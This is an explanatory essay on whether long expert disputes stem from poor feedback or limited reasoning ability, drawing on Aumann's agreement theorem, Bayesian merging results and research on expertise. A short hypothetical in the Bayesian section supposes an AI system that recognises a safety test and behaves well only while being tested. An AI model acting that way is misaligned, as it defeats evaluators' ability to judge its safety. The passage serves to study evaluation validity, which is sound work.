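# Whether Expert Disagreement Reflects Missing Feedback or Limited Intelligence

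## What are the two explanations, and what would tell them apart?

Experts settle some questions quickly and argue about others for decades. Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, but after a century they still disagree about what the calculations describe. There are two common explanations for such long disputes. One is that nobody has a test that would settle the question, and the other is that the question demands more reasoning power than the people working on it have. Better experiments would help in the first case, and greater intelligence in the second. The distinction also matters for AI alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, because developers cannot safely run some of the most informative tests before they release a system.

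In a 1992 paper, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrated the puzzle with his own disagreement with David Lewis. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Lewis believed that the two are compatible, and he already knew the arguments on van Inwagen's side. The blog post *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* quotes the paper's description of Lewis as "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability". In the Philosophy Now interview *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, van Inwagen says that the exchange ultimately comes down to Lewis saying "I don't believe that". Neither man could change the other's mind about the disputed premise, which people who study disagreement call a crux, a question whose answer would change the parties' views on the larger dispute.

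Neither ignorance, nor poor training, nor a gap in talent between the two men can explain this case, but perhaps both men lacked the intelligence to settle the question. Chalmers (2014) reports in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that van Inwagen himself, like Colin McGinn, thinks humans are just not smart enough to answer the big philosophical questions.

That is a version of the limited-ability explanation, the view that experts keep disagreeing because the question exceeds their reasoning ability. If it is right, the considerations that settle the free will question may already be in print, but nobody has been able to put them together. The missing-feedback explanation is the view that experts keep disagreeing mainly where they lack decisive tests, fast feedback or shared criteria. In that case, two people much cleverer than Lewis and van Inwagen could work from the same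 material and disagree for just as long.

### What is missing when feedback is missing

Feedback is information about whether a judgement was right. A field's feedback can be poor because it is slow, unclear or infrequent.

A decisive test is an observation, experiment or proof whose result nearly all competent parties accept as settling a question. Some questions, such as what quantum mechanics means, have no such test. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) describes a survey that the journal *Nature* e-mailed to more than 15,000 researchers, of whom over 1,100 responded. Among respondents, 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, a practical approach that physicists often teach. Another 15% preferred many worlds, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, and 17% chose views on which the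 theory describes only what observers know. These interpretations broadly predict the same results, so experiments give physicists little reason to drop any of them. Anton Zeilinger and Alain Aspect, who shared a Nobel prize in 2022 for work on quantum phenomena, publicly disagreed about whether there is a quantum world at all. Many respondents held their views tentatively, though, as only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct.

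Other questions do get an answer, but slowly and with a lot of noise. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of long-term political forecasting, where highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the setting's lack of validity rather than to the specialists. Validity is how reliably the available cues relate to the outcomes people are judging. It is high in firefighting, because a burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs. Fast feedback doesn't help when validity is low. A stock price already reflects whatever the public knows, so a trader can watch it move every minute and still learn little about where it will go next.

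Experts may also lack shared criteria, which means they haven't agreed, before anyone knows the answer, on what would count as a good answer or as evidence for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether a proof works, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy because reasonable experts may differ. Alignment researchers face many fuzzy tasks. They cannot test a powerful AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as honesty evaluations. Two researchers can accept every score on such an evaluation and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

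Both explanations can become circular. If a decisive test is defined as whatever ends a dispute, then disputes without one continue by definition, and the missing-feedback explanation is empty. Its defenders have to identify poor feedback by other signs, such as whether the rival answers imply different observations and how soon those observations become available. Defenders of the limited-ability explanation likewise need evidence of limited ability other than the failure to agree, since that failure is what they are trying to explain.

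### Ability is not expertise

Ability here means general reasoning ability, which cognitive tests measure. A psychologist can score it without looking at the dispute, which avoids the circularity. It is easy to confuse with expertise, which *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines as domain-specific knowledge that people acquire through experience or training and that leads to superior, reproducible performance. The paper contrasts expertise with intelligence, or "pure reasoning ability".

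Chess shows how much expertise can differ from general intelligence. In experiments that Larrick and Feiler describe, chess masters who looked briefly at a board recalled it better than novices did, but only if the position was one that occurs in real games. They had no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. Their advantage came from a stock of familiar patterns, which transfers poorly to other tasks. Skill at escaping checkmate, for example, has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud.

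The distinction matters because expertise itself depends on feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, people need immediate, accurate feedback about how things relate in order to become experts. Without it, the members of a field can neither settle their questions nor train their judgement, so outsiders may mistake missing feedback for limited intelligence.

"Talent surely matters," Kahneman and Klein write, and they point out that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find unaided. Yet weaker players could recognise that these ideas were right once someone led them through the moves. This is a problem for the simplest form of the limited-ability explanation, because if finding an answer takes genius but checking it does not, one genius is enough to end the dispute. Limited ability can keep a dispute going only if most of the field also fails to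 recognise the right answer when it appears. If most experts could recognise the answer but no one had found it, the likely result would be an open question, on which people admit that they do not know.

### Agreement is not truth

Convergence is a rise over time in how far experts agree on an answer. Chalmers suggests one way to measure the level of agreement, a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

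α = 1 − D₀ / Dₑ

D₀ is the amount of disagreement between pairs of respondents, and Dₑ is the amount that chance alone would produce. If a question has two possible answers and chance means a coin toss, half of all pairs would disagree by chance. When a large field splits 50–50, half of its pairs disagree and α is 0. If the field later splits 80–20, only 32% of pairs disagree and α rises to 0.36, so the field has converged by 0.36.

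This calculation does not depend on which side is right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, although Bowkis and colleagues note that they had no supporting evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. So experts in a field without good feedback may all agree and make the same mistake. The missing-feedback explanation is about why disputes last, and it does not imply that every untested question will be disputed.

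### Three comparisons

The two explanations lead to different expectations about where disagreement should appear, who should agree, and what should bring a dispute to an end.

| Comparison | If feedback is what is missing | If ability is what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions: is disagreement greatest where feedback is poorest? | Yes, even among equally able experts | Only so far as those questions are also harder to reason about |
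| Across people: do the most able agree more? | Little or not at all, since they have the same evidence | Yes, at least if some of them are able enough to see the answer |
| Over time: what does agreement follow? | A new test, instrument or proof | A rise in ability, even with no new evidence |

None of these is a clean experiment. Untestable questions also tend to be difficult, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing different questions. It helps to compare the same people on different tasks. Physicists who disagree about the meaning of quantum mechanics all do the same calculations, and they are just as intelligent when they interpret the theory as when they calculate with it. This favours missing feedback. A defender of limited intelligence can reply that interpretation is harder than calculation, but then needs to explain why without using the disagreement itself as evidence.

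Comparing disagreement among people of different ability can mislead, because the less able may agree on a mistake. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong, compared with 90% at somewhat less selective universities. If everyone answered either 5 or 10 cents, half of all pairs of students would disagree at the top universities and only 18% at the others. The abler group would disagree more because more of its members are right. When the right answer is available, researchers should therefore check whether able people agree on that answer, not only whether they agree with each other.

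If a question is beyond all humans, the most able people may disagree about it as much as anyone else. Finding that they do would count against the idea that differences in ability among experts explain the dispute, but not against van Inwagen's idea that the whole species lacks the ability to settle it. Seniority cannot stand in for ability either, because it measures experience. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down the *Nature* survey by career stage and found a diversity of views in every generation of physicists, which suggests that more experience does not bring agreement.

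A comparison over time offers many chances to see new tests produce agreement but few to see greater reasoning ability do so. New instruments and experiments are common, while sudden rises in human ability are not. Chalmers mentions cognitive enhancement and artificial minds as possible future sources of such a rise. Even the aether dispute is a mixed case, since Michelson and Morley supplied new evidence and Einstein supplied new reasoning.

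Some disputes may have little to do with either explanation. Experts can differ in their values, so two economists who expect a tax to have the same effects may still disagree about whether to levy it. Career incentives and political loyalties can give experts reasons to hold a position regardless of the evidence. Other disputes are verbal, meaning that the parties use a key term in different senses. Chalmers thinks many debates about free will are partly verbal, which may make van Inwagen's puzzle easier to explain. Disagreement can also result from selection, because settled questions leave a field, as physics and psychology left philosophy, and the contentious ones remain. To avoid a related bias, Chalmers measures convergence on the questions that experts thought important at the start of a period, because disagreement is part of what makes a question seem important today.

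Popular opinion doesn't help much in choosing among these causes. *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) describes an earlier survey in which more educated or cognitively able Americans tended to blame scientific disputes on the complexity of the topic and on biased experts, while less educated or less able respondents tended to blame incompetent scientists.

### Why both can be true

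Dieckmann and Johnson also observe that disagreement can have causes in the experts and in the world at the same time. Ability and feedback are more closely connected than that, because how hard a question is depends on the evidence available. A question that seems too hard for us may just be too hard given the evidence we have.

Getting the right answer from a given body of evidence takes some minimum level of reasoning ability. A field fails when its members fall below that minimum. More able members could close the gap, and so could a new test, which changes the evidence and lowers the minimum. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses' skill was expertise rather than general ability, but how much of it they needed also depended on the evidence. Diagnosing the infection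 without the test result took years of practice, and much less was needed once the result was in.

In extreme cases, only one of the explanations can apply. If two theories imply the same observations and no argument favours either, no amount of intelligence will identify the true one. Mathematicians trying to prove a theorem already have the axioms and lack only the reasoning. Most disputes probably fall somewhere in between. Chalmers suggests a "lock-and-key" explanation for philosophy, in which human psychology is poorly suited to a particular kind of question. Bowkis and colleagues also combine the two explanations when they define a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task as one that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think alignment research contains many such tasks.

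## Why can able reasoners who share their evidence keep disagreeing?

Van Inwagen and Lewis knew the same arguments about free will and drew opposite conclusions from them. Economists and statisticians have examined whether such a disagreement means that at least one person reasoned badly, using a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner would respond to evidence.

In the Bayesian account, a reasoner starts with a prior, the probability they give each possibility before seeing a piece of evidence. They then raise the probability of the possibilities that made the evidence likely and lower the probability of the others to get their posterior. For example, someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted, and treats every weighting as equally likely, should put the chance of heads at 1/2. If they toss the coin once and it lands heads, weightings that favour heads become more probable,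 and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 2/3.

Ideal Bayesians never miscalculate, so limited ability cannot explain a dispute between them. A lasting dispute would be a sign that somebody had fallen short of the ideal if ideal Bayesians always came to agree, but it doesn't prove bad reasoning if they can keep disagreeing.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior must have equal posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge, even when they base them on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

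Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people who both consider every possible bias equally likely each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from a single toss or from three heads in four. They then have to keep exchanging revised estimates until they agree.

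Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's probability. In an example from Aumann, with the names changed, there are four equally likely possibilities, W, X, Y and Z, and a claim is true only in W and Z. Alice can tell whether the truth lies in the pair W and X or in the pair Y and Z. Bob can tell only whether it is Z. The truth is W, so Alice gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out Z, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, yet they still disagree. Their numbers are not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out Y, and if the truth were Y, Alice would not know his number.

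Bob now says "1/3" aloud. Alice already knew this, so she stays at 1/2. Her staying there tells Bob that the truth is not Y, because if it were, his remark would have ruled out Z for her and she would have dropped to zero. Bob therefore moves to 1/2 as well.

The theorem's proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth. Alice's private information divides this set into parts, and her posterior for the claim must be the same in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. Her posterior must then equal the probability of the claim given the whole set. The same is true of Bob's, and because he and Alice share a prior, their posteriors must be equal.

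Even when people agree, they may not have pooled what they know. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and then estimate the probability that the two results match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once and neither has a reason to change their estimate, although their two results together would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis made the general point in 1982, according to *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025).

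Aumann's agreement theorem seems to strongly support the limited-ability explanation. Experts in a long dispute publish their views, read each other's replies and often respect each other. If ideal reasoners in that position would agree, somebody in the dispute is not reasoning ideally. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic biases, like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier.

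But even a brilliant person can fall short of the Bayesian ideal, for example by ignoring unwelcome evidence or arguing for sport. Two people can also disagree when neither has made a mistake, because one suspects the other of making one. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), the philosopher Harvey Lederman identified four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, among them that both people commonly know that each of them updates in the Bayesian way, and only on truths. Lederman constructed cases in which two people do update this way, share a prior and commonly know each other's posteriors, but still disagree because they lack common knowledge that they meet all these conditions.

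The assumption of a common prior is the more serious weakness. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If Harsanyi was wrong, two people can start from different priors, calculate correctly, share everything they know and still disagree. Aumann conceded that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree.

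Philosophers disagree about the Uniqueness Thesis, a close relative of Harsanyi's view. The thesis is that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to a claim. If that is true, and van Inwagen and Lewis really had the same evidence, at least one of them was less than fully rational. Philosophers who reject the thesis can instead read Lewis's "I don't believe that" as reporting a different prior, with neither man in error.

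### What it costs to reach agreement

Perhaps ideal reasoners would agree eventually, but only after an absurdly long conversation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), suspected as much and found that he was wrong. In his basic set-up, two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimate of a quantity between 0 and 1. To bring them within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange a number of messages of the order of

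1 / (δε²)

To get within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, for example, they need about 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. Surprisingly, this number does not depend on how much either person knows. Two lifelong scholars need no more messages than two beginners, and each message can be as short as two bits.

Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. Aaronson points out that if both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, which hardly anyone expects in a real disagreement.

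Working out what to believe after each message is much harder than exchanging the messages. A world described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states, and nobody can track that many probabilities when n is 10,000. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate ideal Bayesians so closely that a referee who saw everything they knew and a transcript of what they said could not tell the difference. The time this takes does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in the example with 1,000 messages.

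Aaronson admits that this is not practical, though he expects improvements. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the problem is the assumption of a common prior, which he calls "fundamentally misguided". The result about messages supports him well, but the result about computation leaves more room for the limited-ability explanation than he allows, because the amount of computation required can be independent of how much people know and still be far more than they can do. However, that amount is for one particular procedure, and another may require less.

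An old objection to blaming disagreement on different priors is that whatever made two people's priors differ, such as a choice of career or a kindergarten teacher, was itself an experience. Before that experience, they had the same prior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extend this argument to genes, and then it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would not hold with different DNA. Aaronson replies that Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without being obliged to believe it. He thinks more than one prior may be reasonable, but not that every prior is.

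Later researchers have tried to do without the common prior. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about each patient. Each day they exchange predictions about a new patient until the predictions are close enough, and then both receive the actual outcome. Instead of a common prior, they need a form of calibration. On the days when the doctor predicts 40% and the model then predicts 70%, for example, the event should happen about 70% of the time. The same should hold for other pairs of numbers, and for the doctor's predictions in response to the model's. When both sides meet this condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, the same bound as Aaronson's. Their final predictions are also more accurate than their first ones.

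A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically. Anyone else can learn to meet it by comparing predictions with outcomes. Regular feedback can therefore substitute for a shared prior, at least on questions that recur. It cannot do so on the question of free will, because there is never an outcome to compare with a prediction.

Agreement takes more communication when people have neither outcomes nor a common prior. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) studies groups of people and AI systems that must agree on several objectives. In his procedure, they exchange messages until they can construct a common prior, then continue much as Aaronson's pair do. The number of messages he allows for grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million states. He also proved that, for a broad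 class of such procedures, the number of messages needed must grow with the number of states and with the distance between the original priors. Everyone must still adopt the common prior once they have constructed it, which Aaronson thinks Alice may decline to do.

A reader of Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2026) asked whether two people could reach agreement about an election or the weather just by following the theorem's procedure. Aaronson answered that they could try, and that it would work if they shared a prior, were perfectly honest and rational, and had common knowledge of all this. He left the reader to guess how often people meet these conditions.

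### How shared data close a gap

People with different priors can still move toward agreement if they see enough of the same evidence. Suppose two experts estimate how many years a new kind of battery will last. One expects 10 years and the other 30. Each expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), as does the error in each observation. The precision of a distribution is one divided by its variance, so a narrower curve has a higher precision. Let each prior have a precision of 1, and let both experts see the same n observations, each with precision t. An observation with t = 0.25 then counts a quarter as much as an expert's prior.

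Bayes's rule makes each expert's new estimate a weighted average of their prior estimate m and the average observation x̄:

new estimate = (m + ntx̄) / (1 + nt)

Subtracting one expert's estimate from the other's leaves

gap = 20 / (1 + nt)

| Shared observations (n) | Gap in years if t = 0.25 | Gap in years if t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

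A higher t can represent greater ability. Abler experts might learn more from the same battery test, for instance by noticing that the laboratory was too warm and correcting for it. With 12 observations, this narrows the gap from 5 years to about 1.5. With no observations, the gap is 20 years whatever t is, because the experts have no evidence to interpret. With 100, the gap is nearly gone whether t is high or low. Ability makes the most difference when there are a few observations and they are hard to interpret.

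The formula contains n and t only as a product, so extracting four times as much from each observation helps experts as much as having four times as many observations. When a field has a handful of poor studies and a lasting dispute, "missing feedback" and "limited intelligence" can both be correct descriptions of the same shortage of information.

The gap between the experts' estimates does not depend on the average observation x̄, so it shrinks at the same rate whatever the results are. If every test has the same undetected flaw, the experts will converge on the wrong lifetime.

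### When experts disagree about what the data mean

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result of this kind in 1962. They showed that two people with different priors who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future, provided they agree on which events are possible (as summarized in Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that the agreement covers the whole future path, not just the next observation.

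The proviso is easy to violate because it applies to infinite sequences. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time, and Bob is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but they will never agree, because no run can change a belief held with certainty. According to this theorem, though, experts who keep an open mind should end up with the same forecasts.

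But the theorem is about forecasts of the data, and experts usually want to know about something the data are evidence of. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that people can agree completely about what they will observe and never agree about what it means. An earlier version, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), mentions the experts who disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction despite having access to the same data. The important question in that debate was whether the weapons existed, not how often reports about them would appear.

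People who share evidence can keep disagreeing when they are not quite sure how to interpret it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president deciding on a promotion in an unfamiliar department. The head of the department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her start to doubt what she had been told about the journal.

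Even a small amount of this doubt can keep two people disagreeing forever. Suppose signals come in two kinds, a and b. Alice is almost sure that 70% of them will be a if some hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false. Bob is almost sure that the figures are 75% and 25%. Both also assign a tiny probability to the signals meaning nothing. Alice initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/3, and Bob gives it 2/3.

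Suppose that, after an unlimited number of signals, 70% have been a. Alice becomes almost certain that the hypothesis is true. Bob expected 75% or 25%, and there is too much data for chance to explain the difference, so he decides that the signals are uninformative and keeps his probability at 2/3. If the figure had been 75%, Bob would have become almost certain and Alice would have stayed at 1/3. Whatever the figure, their final probabilities differ by at least 1/3. Yet before the signals arrived, each was almost certain of learning the truth and expected the other to fail.

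Whether doubt has this effect depends on how people treat big surprises. In their main example, Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement survives a little doubt if the probability of a surprise falls very fast with its size, as it does in a normal distribution, but can break down if it falls more slowly. They also found that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs come close together for a long time before they separate. Real experts never have unlimited data, so some may stay close to agreement for their whole careers.

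In a simpler, made-up case, an AI system takes a safety test many times and passes at the rate everyone expects of a safe system. An unsafe system would pass less often if the test is valid, but just as often if it is invalid, perhaps because the system can recognise the test and behave well during it. Two experts both start with a 50% probability that the system is safe, but one gives a 10% chance that the test is invalid and the other gives 70%. Both think the test's validity is independent of whether this system is safe.

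Write u for an expert's initial probability that the test is invalid. A safe system would produce these results whether or not the test is valid, so safety keeps its full weight of 0.5. An unsafe system would produce them only if the test is invalid, which has a weight of 0.5 × u. As the number of tests grows without limit, the other possibility, an unsafe system and a valid test, drops to zero. So each expert's probability that the system is safe approaches

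0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5u) = 1 / (1 + u)

For the trusting expert this is 1/1.1, or 91%. For the sceptic it is 1/1.7, or 59%.

The two experts began with the same opinion about the system, and unlimited shared evidence has moved them 32 percentage points apart. Acemoglu and colleagues proved in 2006 that shared data can widen a disagreement in this way. The experts agree about what the next test will show, as expected from Blackwell and Dubins's work. Each has become more suspicious of the test, because only an invalid test was certain to give these results. The trusting expert's probability that the test is invalid has risen from 10% to 18%, and the sceptic's from 70% to 82%.

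Neither expert has made a mistake, and neither would gain anything from a higher t, since the pass rate is already known exactly. They lack shared criteria for interpreting a pass. Running the same test again won't help them, but trying it on systems they already know to be unsafe might, because the results would give them evidence about u. If those systems failed as often as they would on a valid test, the sceptic would have a reason to move towards the trusting expert's view.

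All of this assumes that the evidence is fixed, but in practice able people do a good deal to shape it. Ability can therefore help even when data is missing, if someone is able enough to find a way to get some. A researcher who studies how the safety test works might see that an unsafe system would pass it, and could explain this to both experts without running anything. An abler researcher might also invent a better test. In the battery example, that would raise n above zero, which no increase in t can do.

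Ideal Bayesians also know every consequence of their beliefs, so unlike real experts, they never have to discover a proof. Van Inwagen and Lewis may have lacked an argument nobody had thought of yet, and neither the batteries nor the safety test includes anything that corresponds to such an argument.

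## Do experts judge well and agree mainly where feedback is good?

Real experts have to learn which evidence to rely on, and some kinds of work offer much better chances to learn this than others. If missing feedback is the main cause of lasting disagreement, experts who get good feedback should agree more. They should also judge more accurately. Psychologists who compare occupations have mostly measured accuracy.

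### Which occupations produce good judges?

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found serious errors. Cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts in fields like physics, and found them superior to novices in nearly every way. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied.

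Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau, in his review of occupations, found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

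Differences in general intelligence don't explain this pattern well. Psychiatrists and court judges go through long, selective training, yet they are on the list of poor performers, while grain inspectors are on the list of good performers. Shanteau looked instead for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

| Feature of the work | Where experts do well | Where experts do poorly |
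|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Things, which stay the same | Behaviour, which changes |
| Type of problem | Repetitive and fairly predictable | Unique and less predictable |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Method | Objective analysis, often of one part at a time | Subjective analysis of the whole problem |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |
| Do experts agree on what they are looking at? | Yes | No |

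These features tend to occur together. A grain inspector gets feedback, but also has a simpler problem than a psychiatrist and meets it more often, so we cannot tell from the lists how much of the difference is due to feedback. Using the lists to argue that good conditions produce agreement is also partly circular, because agreement is one of the conditions (the last row).

Later researchers, such as Thomas and Lawrence (2018) in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use task characteristics to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than those in others. But a suitable task is only one of five components in Shanteau's theory. The others are knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, good decision strategies and the cognitive skills to make tough decisions.

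### How skilled intuition develops

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began their joint paper. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition fails. They agreed on most points, and found their sharpest remaining differences were emotional.

Kahneman and Klein's account starts from Klein's research on the commanders of firefighting companies. Commanders usually thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as Klein and his colleagues had expected. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's explanation that intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory.

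If that is right, skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, since otherwise there is nothing to recognise. It also requires an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, while a child can learn to tell dogs from cats after far fewer than 10,000 examples.

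People have intuitions even when neither requirement is met, and these feel no different from skilled ones. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident about individual candidates. Confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Two experts who disagree may therefore both feel certain when neither has good reason to.

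Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they call this "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Financial analysts may be able to judge whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Psychotherapists get plenty of short-term feedback, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous.

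Fractionated expertise is better evidence than Shanteau's lists because it involves the same people doing different tasks, as with the physicists who agree about calculations but not about interpretation. But the tasks still differ in difficulty as well as in feedback. Fraud, for example, is hard to spot partly because someone is trying to hide it.

### When feedback does not help

Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, separate two conditions that Shanteau's lists combine: whether the cues in an environment are related to the outcomes at all, and whether people get the continuous, fast and accurate feedback they need to learn those relationships. Roulette gives excellent feedback, since a gambler sees where the ball lands after every spin, but a balanced wheel has no relationships to learn. Gamblers may still believe they have found a pattern and keep playing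 until they run out of money.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the word "wicked" for environments in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and the patient would later fall ill. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

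| | Feedback is fast and accurate | Feedback is scarce or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Cues are related to outcomes | Chess | Diagnosing typhoid with unwashed hands |
| Cues are barely related to outcomes | Roulette | Long-term political forecasting |

The typhoid case shows why agreement is not a reliable sign of good feedback. If every doctor on the ward had examined patients in the same way, they could all have agreed, correctly, on who would fall ill while misunderstanding why. More feedback of the same kind would have made them more confident. A doctor who thought of examining some patients with clean hands could have found the mistake, so reasoning ability may matter a good deal in a wicked environment.

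*Expertise*, a post on a philosophy blog, uses "wicked" more broadly, for any environment where feedback is delayed or only weakly related to competence, and gives firefighting as an example. If firefighters' feedback is that poor, the skill of Klein's commanders is evidence against the idea that skill requires good feedback. Kahneman and Klein suggest that commanders also learn from the many fires they imagine and discuss with colleagues, which could explain how they become skilled despite poor feedback.

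### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock's study of political specialists is the best-known evidence that experts can fail completely. In the study, which took about fifteen years, the specialists' long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events were no better than those of newspaper readers. Waters and Gobet describe the specialists' medium- and long-term predictions as no better than chance.

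Kahneman and Klein blame the environment because the experts failed so consistently. "The task is simply impossible," they write. They ask us to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can know how. If large events depend on accidents like these, greater intelligence wouldn't help a forecaster predict them, because the accidents give no advance sign.

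This conclusion goes further than the result. Tetlock compared experts with newspaper readers, which tests whether specialist knowledge helps but not whether reasoning ability does. The two groups might have done equally badly because the events were unpredictable, or because the available cues were too subtle for either group. If more able people made better long-term forecasts, "impossible" would be too strong.

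Waters and Gobet also think the task is largely unpredictable, but they add that political forecasters get very few chances to learn. Someone trying to predict what Vladimir Putin will do in the war in Ukraine has hardly any comparable cases to learn from, which they compare to mastering a chess opening from a handful of games. Forecasters of AI risk have the same difficulty. Where the problem is too few cases, forecasters might be able to learn the weak patterns that exist if they had more cases or a better way of analysing the few they have.

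### Separating the task from the judge

Psychologists have a method for separating the difficulty of a task from the skill of the person doing it, called the lens model. In a typical study, a judge sees several cues about each case and predicts an outcome. Researchers then calculate the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Leaving out a term that is usually small, the model breaks this correlation into three parts:

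accuracy ≈ predictability × knowledge × consistency

Predictability is how closely the outcome follows the best statistical weighting of the cues. Knowledge is how closely the judge's weighting matches that best weighting. Consistency is how reliably the judge applies the same weighting from case to case.

Suppose a judge scores 0.9 for both knowledge and consistency. The judge will look like an expert on a task with a predictability of 0.95, where their accuracy will be about 0.77, but incompetent on a task with a predictability of 0.3, where it will be about 0.24.

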